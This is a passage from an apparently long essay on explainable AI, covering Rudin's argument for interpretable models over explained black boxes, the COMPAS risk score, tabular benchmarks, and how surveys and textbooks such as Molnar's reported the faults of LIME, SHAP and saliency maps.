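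They then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict what was left of the general and violent scores, using four methods, each with and without race. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by about 2% to 3%. They also had none of the answers on work, education and drug use that enter the scores. Their analysis therefore undermines ProPublica's inference without settling whether COMPAS depends on race. It doesn't affect the gap in wrong labels, which ProPublica found without the surrogate.

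Rudin compares COMPAS with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule must reduce training error by at least half a percentage point. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Rudin and four co-authors compared such rule lists with COMPAS on ten test sets, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. The rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test sets. Dressel and Farid likewise found that a linear model with two features nearly matched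 COMPAS (*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, 2018). The company behind COMPAS, equivant, doubted in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had tested their model on independent data, and took the similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well.

Both models were wrong for about a third of the defendants, so the rule list only matches a rather weak model. The comparison also ignores some of the information in COMPAS, which gives ten risk levels, while the rule list gives only yes or no. Both models had much higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white ones, so simplicity did not remove the racial gap. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) note in a reply to their critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, that they don't recommend using the rule list. Its advantage is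 that people can see and criticise what it computes.

Rudin also argues that complicated models make typing errors more likely. If 1% of entries are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a form with n entries has at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. She says COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, but equivant objects that most of the 137 questions concern defendants' needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker later acknowledged that the violent score uses at most 26 of the questions. The counts of six and 26 may both be right, because COMPAS combines groups of answers into subscales before it computes the score.

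| Number of inputs | Forms with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 (Rudin's figure for COMPAS) | 73% |
| 26 (questions behind the violent score) | 23% |
| 6 (equivant's figure for the risk score) | 6% |
| 3 (age, sex and prior offences) | 3% |

The shorter form is still safer, but the difference may be far smaller than Rudin's figure implies. Not every error changes a score, and errors can affect simple models too. Rudin, Wang and Coker describe a case in California in which someone mistyped a defendant's record into a very simple scoring system. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial.

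A better argument for openness is that judges often have information the model doesn't use. Rudin reports that COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. She contrasts it with a scoring system that fits on a card, which adds one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and has two further items about arrests. A 22-year-old with two ordinary prior arrests gets 2 points, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years; 1 point corresponds to 50%. A judge can see how much each fact counts and weigh other facts against the score.

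COMPAS illustrates the harm of secrecy better than the harm of complexity. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it without machine learning, and its formula would probably be interpretable if the company published it. The case therefore provides little evidence about deep networks, which people can't follow even with full access.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Rudin questions many researchers' belief that the most accurate models are necessarily the hardest to understand. In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, included a chart of this trade-off in its call for proposals on explainable AI. Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also asks whether it would be fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

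Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables in which each column is meaningful in itself, such as age or number of arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as explained black boxes on FICO's data.

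The simplest models do less well on large benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo rating, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons for every one it loses (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The top method, a tuned neural network, had 1,569 points and the best linear model had 919, so the network should win about 98% of the time. Because a win can be tiny, the benchmark also compares each method's error with the lowest error any method achieved on the same dataset. On average, the lowest error was 6.4% below the top network's and 30.6% below the linear model's. A 30% reduction would bring an error of 0.10 down to 0.07, which could matter a great deal in medicine.

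Foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then predict on a new one, have since taken the lead. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on the same 51 datasets, and the top one wins about 95% of its comparisons with the others. One foundation model, *TabFM* (2026), beat both tuned tree ensembles and automated systems that had four hours for each task. Rudin, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even logistic regression is often difficult to beat on tables and that neural networks generally have no advantage there, but this no longer holds as a general statement.

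Linear models are only the simplest interpretable models, however. Generalized additive models, like the one in Kaur and colleagues' study, remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). They fall behind when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own benchmark covers 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets but no black boxes, so it can't test for that trade-off. In the benchmark, methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

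Rudin could reply that a benchmark keeps the data fixed, whereas in practice people improve the data once they understand a model. The grid project showed that this is a real advantage of interpretable models, but a team could also use one to clean the data and then train a black box on the result. For either case, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends starting with a simple model, adding complexity gradually and measuring what each step gains. The paper cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

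A short rule list about pixels would be useless for images, so Rudin defines interpretability differently for them. She describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with prototypes, typical parts of training pictures. To recognise a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with prototypical ones and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for the species. These comparisons are part of the network's calculation, so showing them to a user is not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train than ordinary ones but about as accurate as the black boxes they derive from. Rudin, Chen and colleagues go further and write that interpretable networks match black boxes even on the most challenging image benchmarks.

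The evidence they cite comes from papers that propose such networks. Rudin herself warns that researchers tend to choose favourable datasets and to tune their own methods more carefully than rival ones, and her warning applies here too. A prototype network is also only partly interpretable. The user can see which parts the network treats as similar, but nobody can easily follow how its deep layers produce the similarity score.

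### Many equally good models

Rudin suggests why accurate simple models might exist for so many problems. The Rashomon set of a dataset contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best. If this set is large and its models make diverse predictions, she argues, it probably includes a simple one. Noisy outcomes fit this argument because they make models of similar accuracy hard to tell apart. In a test on 1,000 defendants, chance alone shifts a measured accuracy of 66% by about 1.5 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish models whose accuracies differ by less than that, and a model with only three rules can compete with more complex ones.

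She presents this as a hypothesis. A large set is likely to contain a simple model, but this isn't guaranteed. When the right answer depends reliably on a complicated pattern, as in speech recognition, every model that performs nearly as well as the best one may be complicated.

A large Rashomon set also means that the choice of model affects people's lives. Two models that are each right about 66 of 100 defendants can disagree about as many as 68 of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* proved that equally good models can also rank correlated features differently. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. But a court or a bank can choose the model that suits its own interests, as the bank in Bordt and colleagues' argument did with explanations. With an interpretable model, the public can at least read the rule and object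 to it.

Large language models are the clearest case in which no interpretable substitute exists. Rudin and Carlson (2019) wrote in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even for deep networks. But nobody has built a rule list, an additive model or a prototype network that can converse, write software and prove theorems as the language models of 2026 do. That doesn't justify using a language model to score loan applicants, since a simple model of their finances may work equally well. Models have to be compared on the decision at hand. If only a language model can do the job, people have to choose between a black box with imperfect checks and no model at all.

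### The case for post-hoc explanation

Defenders of post-hoc explanations accept that they are approximate but deny that this makes them worthless. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that doctors' explanations of their own judgments often don't match the process that led to them either, yet people rely on them. An explanation can be worth having if it helps a doctor decide when to follow a model. The paper cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the black box came with saliency maps. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

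This is good evidence that explanations can improve the use of a black box. It doesn't show that an explained black box is better than an interpretable model, because the study compared the explained black box with an unexplained one. Hatherley and colleagues also report less favourable studies, in which explanations made people rely too much on a model or made people and model perform worse together. They recommend safeguards, such as making doctors record their own judgment before they see the model's output.

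They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. If that finding holds, doctors can gain some causal understanding of a model without seeing its calculation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly describes post-hoc explanations as accounts of how a model behaved rather than how it functions. But gaining such understanding depends on the method. In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, predictions of the effect of changes based on SHAP and integrated gradients were about as bad as guesses.

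The defence is more convincing in science. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that scientists have always learned from simplified models that are strictly false, and that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world. In Oh's main example, Klein and colleagues used attributions to study a network that detected type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue. The attributions suggested that fat cells lie closer to the hormone-producing islets in people with the disease. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the idea statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass index. The attributions only had to suggest a hypothesis, because the evidence came from the measurements.

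A defendant is in a different position, because the court acts on the model's output rather than on a later experiment. An interpretable model may be wrong about the world, but its explanation accurately describes how it reached the decision, which a post-hoc explanation may fail to do. Oh limits the defence to supervised models in science, leaves ethical questions aside and admits that nobody has yet specified how good an approximation must be.

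Rudin, Chen and colleagues reply to defenders of explained black boxes that a plausible explanation gives a black box undeserved authority and discourages people from looking for an equally accurate interpretable model. They also reject a popular thought experiment in which a patient must choose between a highly accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. They write that an interpretable robot surgeon would remove the dilemma. That is true if one can be built, but they infer that it can from results on image benchmarks, which test very different tasks from surgery.

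Rudin's position allows many uses of black boxes and post-hoc methods. Rudin, Chen and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and for results people can check and correct, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan. Rudin also accepts that saliency maps can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores. She even writes that explaining one network would have revealed that it relied on the word "portable" in X-rays, a more optimistic claim than Adebayo and colleagues' experiments support.

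For high-stakes decisions, Rudin considers a policy that would forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Sellers would resist, since few customers would pay for a model made of three short rules. She also suggests a weaker policy, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A court in Broward County would then have learned that COMPAS was no more accurate than a few rules. A hospital might learn that its black box makes 30% fewer errors than the best interpretable model, and could decide whether that is worth the loss of transparency.

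## What did surveys, textbooks and courses teach, and when did they report the faults?

A court or hospital that follows Rudin's advice has to compare a black box with an interpretable model, so it needs staff who know how far they can trust an explanation. Many of them will have learned about saliency maps, LIME and SHAP from a survey, textbook, course or software package rather than from the research papers. Whether they know about the faults depends on which ones those sources covered, and when.

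### Warnings from 2016 and 2017

Criticism of post-hoc explanation appeared the same year as LIME. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and cautioned against "blindly embracing" post-hoc explanations. Lipton compared them to the reasons people give for college admissions, where praise for an applicant's leadership or originality often disguises racial or gender discrimination. A developer who adjusts explanations until people like them could produce similarly misleading ones, perhaps without meaning to. In 2019, Slack and colleagues built a working example of explanations that hid a model's discrimination.

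Lipton also wrote that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. He inferred this because a gradient describes only one point, and Ghorbani and colleagues supplied the experiments in 2017. Lipton wanted anyone who claims that a post-hoc method makes a model interpretable to name an objective and show evidence that the method achieves it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, worked out what such evidence could look like. They thought that researchers largely relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of testing:

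- Application-grounded tests put the explanation to its real use, for example by checking whether doctors make better diagnoses with it.
- Human-grounded tests give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation.
- Functionally grounded tests involve no people and measure a formal substitute for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses.

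They recommended tests without people mainly for types of model that experiments with people had already validated. Their long-term plan was a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well the method worked on that task, such as how much a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. They admitted that filling it in would be expensive.

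By this standard, the original evidence for LIME and SHAP was thin. It came from simplified tasks in which students looked at pictures of huskies and online workers divided quiz winnings. Kim later co-authored two of the papers that tested saliency maps, by Kindermans and colleagues (2017) and Adebayo and colleagues (2018). The critics therefore worked inside the field, where survey writers could easily have found their work.

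### DARPA and the surveys of 2018

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They trace the abbreviation XAI to 2004 but report, citing a survey by Adadi and Berrada (2018), that it became popular only through DARPA's work on explainable AI. DARPA wanted models that were explainable without losing much accuracy, and explanations that helped users trust a system appropriately. It proposed three strategies. One was to combine deep learning with other methods so that people could extract the concepts a network had learned. Another was to build interpretable models, the main alternative to post-hoc explanation. The third was model induction, a post-hoc approach that infers a simpler model from a black box's inputs and outputs, as LIME does for a single prediction.

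Later surveys classified these methods. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) distinguished four problems: imitating a whole black box, explaining one prediction, inspecting a model's general behaviour and building a transparent model from the start. They listed LIME and Grad-CAM as methods for explaining one prediction.

They did report some faults. They called the explanations from Grad-CAM and similar methods "aesthetically pleasing, heuristic", and said a weakness of LIME was that it must turn every kind of data into on/off features. They also said that methods for images and text should not, in theory, alter their inputs completely at random, and cited the LIME paper as an exception. Hooker and Mentch developed a similar objection to unrealistic inputs in 2019.

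But Guidotti and colleagues' 115 references include neither of the late-2017 papers by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues. A revised version from June 2018 still omitted them. The list also lacks SHAP, which came out before either paper. Since they missed a promising new method as well as the criticism, the speed of the field probably explains the gaps better than any wish to protect the methods.

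A survey can also omit details of an experiment. Guidotti and colleagues cite the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow as an example of an accidental fault in training data, but Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the 20 training photographs to produce that fault. The survey therefore makes a demonstration with a planted error look like a discovery made in practice, which would be much stronger evidence that explanations are useful.

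DARPA's programme partly funded *Explaining Explanations*, a survey by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018). They presented LIME as a simple stand-in for a complicated model, and liked that its user can measure both how complex the stand-in is and how closely it matches the original. They listed saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and noted that researchers often judged such methods only by eye.

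They demanded more evidence than Guidotti and colleagues did. They thought it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people cannot understand. They also recommended checking whether an explanation reveals a model's known bias. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2020 with birds pasted onto skies. For saliency maps, they described a test that covers each part of an image in turn, records how much the model's output changes, and compares those changes with the map. Tomsett and colleagues later showed that tests of this type can give contradictory results.

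Gilpin and colleagues revised their survey in February 2019, four months after *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. The revised version cites neither that paper nor the two critical papers from 2017. A student who relied on it would have learned that researchers had not assessed explanations systematically, but not that guided backpropagation had failed a test.

Both surveys cite the early warnings. Guidotti and colleagues refer to Lipton's paper as a general overview of the problem and to Doshi-Velez and Kim's as a source of unanswered questions, while Gilpin and colleagues summarise the three levels of testing at length. Doshi-Velez and Kim had called for experiments, but by 2021 Schwalbe and Finzel described their paper as one that others often cite as a basis for formal definitions.

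Shorter surveys sometimes warned readers more directly. In July 2018, *Machine Learning Interpretability* pointed out that explanations of a network's behaviour near one input can mislead because they hold only in that region. It then introduced LIME as another attempt at such a local explanation.

### A reference work for newcomers

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), covered about 400 publications and was intended as a reference work for newcomers. It appeared in a journal in 2020. Schwalbe and Finzel name it among the most relevant and most cited surveys, along with those by Gilpin and colleagues and by Adadi and Berrada.

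Barredo Arrieta and colleagues placed LIME among the best-known methods of its type. They called SHAP a "fruitful" contribution with desirable properties that its predecessors lacked (local accuracy, missingness and consistency). Lundberg and Lee had promoted SHAP with the same argument. Sundararajan and Najmi had objected only a few months earlier that the axioms apply to a function built from the model, not to the model itself.

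They were more open about problems in the field as a whole. Researchers named their methods inconsistently and might call much the same picture a saliency map, a salient mask or a heatmap. Researchers also had no agreed measures of quality. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that claims about explainability had no solid basis without such measures, but left it to the community to design them.

They also drew a tentative version of DARPA's chart of accuracy against interpretability, which Rudin had criticised for having no data behind it, and added a region where explanation methods might improve the trade-off. But they endorsed guidelines under which developers should consider interpretable models first and choose a black box only when its extra power suits the problem. A reader could therefore find support in the survey for either Rudin's conclusion or the belief she was attacking.

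At the end of 2020, *Interpretability and Explainability* still found no uniform standard for computational measures of explanation quality, and described evaluation as largely an open problem. It gave one of Ribeiro and colleagues' own experiments as a good example of testing explanations with people.

General warnings like this are true but give users little help in choosing a method, because they apply equally to the plain gradient, which passed the randomization tests, and to guided backpropagation, which failed them. Users need to know which method failed, on which test and by how much.

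### "Readiness and stability"

By the autumn of 2020 some experts thought that the field was settling down. In *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) wrote that it "approaches a state of readiness and stability". As evidence they pointed to the growing number of surveys, the consolidation of terms, start-ups, tools from large technology companies, and open-source packages. Their examples were iml and DALEX for the programming language R, and Alibi and InterpretML for Python. (They could have added the SHAP library and Captum, which collects attribution methods for networks built with the PyTorch software.)

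They knew about the methods' weaknesses and counted a better understanding of them as a further sign of maturity, citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in the case of saliency maps. This is a reasonable use of "readiness", since engineers build safely with many materials that have known weaknesses.

But the weaknesses they listed as unsolved were basic ones, including the lack of known correct explanations and the problems that correlated features cause. Many methods also don't report how uncertain their scores are, and most measures of feature importance don't correct for multiple testing. If a dataset has 100 irrelevant features and each has a 5% chance of looking important, about five will look important.

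Most of their signs of readiness also measure how widely people had adopted the methods. Surveys, start-ups and packages can multiply even if the explanations are unfaithful. Only one item on their list, the better understanding of the methods' weaknesses, depends on testing, and much of that testing had found problems.

Software can spread a method even faster than a survey, because people can use the method without reading about it. Its defaults can also determine which version of a disputed method people use. The SHAP software for tree models, for example, switched to the marginal version while researchers were still arguing about which version was right. Programmers who accept the default may not know there was a choice. The studies by Kaur and Krishna and their colleagues found that availability also influences trust.

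### Books for specialists and for beginners

The first major book on explaining deep networks, *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2019), included a critique alongside the methods. Samek, one of the inventors of LRP, edited the collection with others, and one chapter is Kindermans and colleagues' paper on the unreliability of saliency methods. Two years later the collection was standard reading, and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) cites it along with the LIME paper.

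An edited volume suits an unsettled field because inventors and critics can each write chapters. It is less suitable for beginners, who have to work out for themselves whether the criticism in one chapter applies to a method in another.

Trade books address those beginners. Hall and Gill, of the software company H2O.ai, wrote a short e-book on interpretability for data scientists. According to the publisher's description, the second edition puts less emphasis on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This change moved the book towards Rudin's position, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues still drew the trade-off as a curve.

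Packt's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* is a longer practical guide, which the publisher recommends to self-taught enthusiasts as well as professionals. In its advertisement for the second edition (2024), Packt promises a toolkit that includes SHAP and helps readers build fairer, safer and more reliable models. The exercises use COMPAS scores, among other data. The advertisement is poor evidence of what the chapters teach, but it shows what Packt expects buyers to want from SHAP. The experiments by Kaur and colleagues and by Slack and colleagues give less reason for confidence in SHAP.

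### Molnar's textbook

Christoph Molnar, the first author of the article on readiness and stability, also wrote *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the textbook that comes closest to a standard work. Molnar recalls in the introduction that he expected plenty of material on the subject and found only scattered papers and blog posts. The first edition came out in 2019 and the second in 2022 (Molnar, 2022). The third, Leanpub's *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)* (2025), dates from March 2025 and has 364 pages. Molnar compares the book's development to that of software. The text is public, and readers can report mistakes and suggest corrections at any time.

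The book is unusually blunt about saliency maps for a textbook. In the chapter *Saliency Maps*, Molnar explains the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, then reports the findings of Ghorbani, Kindermans, Adebayo and their colleagues, including the failure of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. He mocks researchers who publish a method because its pictures look about right, calls the situation "very unsatisfactory", and asks for better evaluation instead of more saliency methods.

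But the chapter also simplifies the debate. Molnar presents Tomsett and colleagues' work as criticism of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, although they tested faithfulness metrics, not that paper's randomization tests. Molnar also lists the plain gradient among the methods that Kindermans and colleagues examined and writes that the explanations changed, so a reader could easily miss that the plain gradient's maps stayed the same. The chapter lists integrated gradients among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested but doesn't include whether it passed, so students don't learn that the result depends on whether the scores keep their signs.

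The newest work Molnar cites in this chapter dates from 2020. Yona and Greenfeld defended guided backpropagation in 2021, Binder and colleagues criticised the use of the weight test to rank methods in 2022, and Hedström and colleagues published revised tests in 2024. The chapter cites none of these papers. Students in 2025 could thus read the original criticism of saliency maps in the field's best-known textbook without learning that other researchers had disputed it.

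For the third edition, Molnar added boxes with tips and warnings throughout the book. In the saliency chapter's box, he warns that small changes to an image can produce drastically different maps, and advises readers to always validate an explanation with several methods. This advice is hard to reconcile with Krishna and colleagues' finding that users often compare several methods already, but seldom have a principled way to settle disagreements between them.

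In Molnar's own examples, the methods highlight different parts of the same image. One photograph shows a dog behind a copy of the book, and the network classifies it as a greyhound with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. For a bowl of ramen, SmoothGrad marks some of the ingredients and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Molnar concludes that we just don't know what the network used in either case.

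Comparing methods is still worthwhile if the user treats disagreement as a reason to investigate. The three maps of the greyhound leave it unclear whether the network relies on the dog or the book, and covering the book and running the network again would help to answer this. Agreement between the maps would have been less informative. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, for example, agree about the dog partly because SmoothGrad averages plain gradients. Advice to check an explanation by changing the input would therefore help readers more than advice to consult more methods.

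The chapter ends by recommending software. Molnar describes the iNNvestigate library as one of the most comprehensive. Its methods include guided backpropagation, whose failure the chapter has just reported. Keeping discredited methods available is useful to researchers who want to compare them, but a programmer who uses the library without reading the textbook may not learn that they are discredited.

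### The order of events

The table sets the early papers, surveys and books against the criticism.

| | Saliency maps | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | Lundberg and Lee, 2017 |
| Early experiments that found faults | Ghorbani and colleagues, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017 | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018 | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018 |
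| Major surveys | Guidotti and colleagues, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018 | Guidotti and colleagues, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018 | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, 2019 |
| Early books | The collection edited by Samek, 2019 | Molnar, 2019 | Molnar, 2019 (as Shapley values) |
| Other major criticism | Nie and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Slack and colleagues, 2019; Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | Sundararajan and Najmi, Janzing and colleagues, 2019; Kumar and colleagues, 2020; Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022 |

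Researchers had reported faults in saliency maps before the first textbooks appeared. Lipton's warning, two sets of experiments, a theorem about guided backpropagation and the randomization tests all came out between 2016 and 2018, and three of these papers were available before the first major survey. Anyone who left out these faults in 2019 or later could have found them in the published literature.

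Most of the evidence against LIME and SHAP appeared after 2018. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had shown that year that slight noise could change the explanations of both methods, but the main objections to SHAP's guarantees date from the second half of 2019 onwards, as do Slack and colleagues' deceptive classifiers. Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022, and Bilodeau and colleagues published their impossibility theorems in the same year as Molnar's second edition. Most studies of whether explanations help people to find faults in models also appeared in 2020 or later. An author who finished a book in 2018 could therefore have warned readers that LIME and SHAP were unstable, but not that a positive SHAP score reveals little about how the model's output changes when the feature increases.

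The methods also differed in age when the books covered them. Saliency maps were six years old when the collection edited by Samek came out, while LIME was three and SHAP two when Molnar's first edition appeared. Because the books belonged to a single wave of interest in explainable AI, SHAP, the newest method, entered them with the shortest record of testing. It also came with a uniqueness theorem, which writers with little experimental evidence could cite instead, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did.

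We can't tell from these dates how much the omissions mattered. Many readers of a survey go on to the original papers, and some learn about the faults from colleagues. But a warning in the textbook matters most for people who will read nothing else.

### Teaching and use in 2025 and 2026

The methods remain standard. Molnar reports that his textbook has thousands of citations, and that both teachers and working data scientists regularly use it. He is describing his own book, but there is other evidence. The University of Pennsylvania's course on trustworthy machine learning taught all three methods in 2024, and Bau, a co-author of the survey by Gilpin and colleagues, published course notes on saliency maps the same year.

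Researchers also continue to apply the methods, as in the 2026 studies of crop diseases and credit risk. Both studies included a check on the explanations, so the criticism has reached some users. These examples don't show what share of developers run any check, and researchers who publish on explainability are probably more careful than most.

Teachers also continue to add warnings. On 1 April 2025, less than three weeks after the third edition came out, Molnar explained in *Mindful Modeler*, a newsletter for data scientists, that the interpretation of SHAP values depends on the reference data. He used the example of a professional basketball player who is two metres tall, which is unusual in the general population but not among other players. If a model uses height, the player's height can therefore get a large SHAP value when the reference data come from the general population and a value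 near zero when they come from other players, even though the model is the same.

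## When should a young field write its first textbook?

By the time Molnar wrote that newsletter, SHAP had been in textbooks for about six years. An author in 2019 could have waited until researchers had found more of its faults, but programmers were already using SHAP and needed something to read about it. Historians and sociologists have studied what happens when scientists turn research into teaching material, and their work helps to weigh waiting against writing early.

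### What a textbook does to a field

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that textbooks prepare students for "normal science", research that builds on achievements the whole field accepts. Students learn these achievements by working through standard examples and exercises, and they also learn what counts as a good problem and a good answer. Textbook authors leave out most of the old disputes, so the past looks like steady progress towards the present view.

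On this account, a textbook records an agreement that already exists. Kuhn noted that writers on optics before Newton had no such agreement, so each had to build the subject from its foundations. Explainable AI was in a similar position when Lipton complained that researchers did not agree on what "interpretable" meant, so the first textbook authors had to create some of the agreement themselves. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background is a standard example of the kind Kuhn described. Students who learn it come to expect explanations to expose a model's shortcuts, although attributions are much worse at exposing faults that are harder to see.

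The microbiologist Ludwik Fleck described how claims move from journals to handbooks in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). In journals, researchers present their claims as provisional and personal. Handbook editors select some of these claims and arrange them into a system, and the claims lose their hedges. Software can remove hedges too. For example, Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye and only conjectured that they better reflect how a network classifies, but a programmer who calls SmoothGrad from a software library gets the map without that caveat.

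In the early 1970s, the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton used "codification" more narrowly, to mean condensing many findings into a few connected theoretical statements. They argued that newcomers reach the frontier of a codified field sooner because they can learn principles instead of a mass of cases. SHAP looked like codification in this sense because Lundberg and Lee had brought several methods under one formula, which probably made it attractive to textbook authors. But the formula unified how the methods calculate their scores and did not establish whether people could use those scores correctly.

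In *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983), Stephen Cole distinguished a field's core, the small stock of knowledge that everyone accepts, from its research frontier. He found that physicists disagreed at the frontier about as much as sociologists did, but that physics textbooks mostly cited old work while sociology textbooks mostly cited recent work. The first textbooks on explainable AI drew heavily on the frontier, covering methods that were only two or three years old.

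### The case for each choice

An early textbook gives a field a common vocabulary, which explainable AI lacked. It also saves newcomers from having to piece the subject together, as Molnar did. And it can put the criticism in one place. A student can learn from one chapter of Molnar's book what would otherwise take four or five papers.

The case for waiting is that a book spreads its errors along with its methods, and readers take a method's inclusion as a recommendation. Corrections also arrive late. In 2025, Molnar's chapter on saliency maps still cited nothing published after 2020. An author who waits can leave out methods that fail in the meantime, rather than having to persuade readers to unlearn them.

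Delaying a textbook protects people from a method only if they would otherwise have learned it from the book. If they pick up SHAP from its software anyway, the delay means they use it with less advice. Hardly anyone in Kaur and colleagues' survey understood the scores in the charts they were looking at.

### Did books spread the methods?

The order of events suggests that books did not start the spread of LIME and SHAP. The inventors of both methods released software at about the same time as their papers, in 2016 and 2017, and Molnar's first edition followed in 2019. Demand also came from outside research. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the European Union's data protection regulation, which many people read as requiring explanations of automated decisions, took effect in May 2018. The practitioners in Kaur's and Krishna's studies often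 trusted a method because it was popular, well documented or backed by a convincing paper. Molnar now sells the textbook with a second book on SHAP in the *Ultimate ML interpretability bundle*. The second book looks more like a response to demand for SHAP than a cause of it.

Books may still have carried the methods from early users to everyone else, because instructors tend to teach what a textbook covers. Several kinds of evidence could separate the causes:

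- Translations appear in different countries at different times. If books drive uptake, downloads of the SHAP software should rise in a country after a translation comes out there, compared with countries that have none.
- Laws bind some industries more than others. If regulation drives uptake, lenders should have adopted the methods before advertisers did, and European companies should have sped up around 2018.
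- Software defaults change on a known date. When the SHAP software for tree models switched to the marginal version, people who learn from software would have switched with it, whatever their textbook taught.
- People copy mistakes. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, used repeated misprints in reference lists to estimate that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it. If Molnar's slip about how the plain gradient did in Kindermans and colleagues' test turned up in company guidelines or lecture notes, it would probably have come from the book.

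Without such data, my best guess is that software and demand led people to use the methods, while books influenced how they interpreted the results. If so, the case for waiting to write a textbook is weaker, and a warning in the software may reach more users than one in a book.

### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Mechanistic interpretability, a younger branch of the field, now faces the same choice. It studies a network's internal parts and how they combine to produce its behaviour, instead of scoring its inputs. Early researchers found that some neurons, the obvious parts to study, were "polysemantic", meaning that they responded to apparently unrelated things. The most famous example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its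 own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons.

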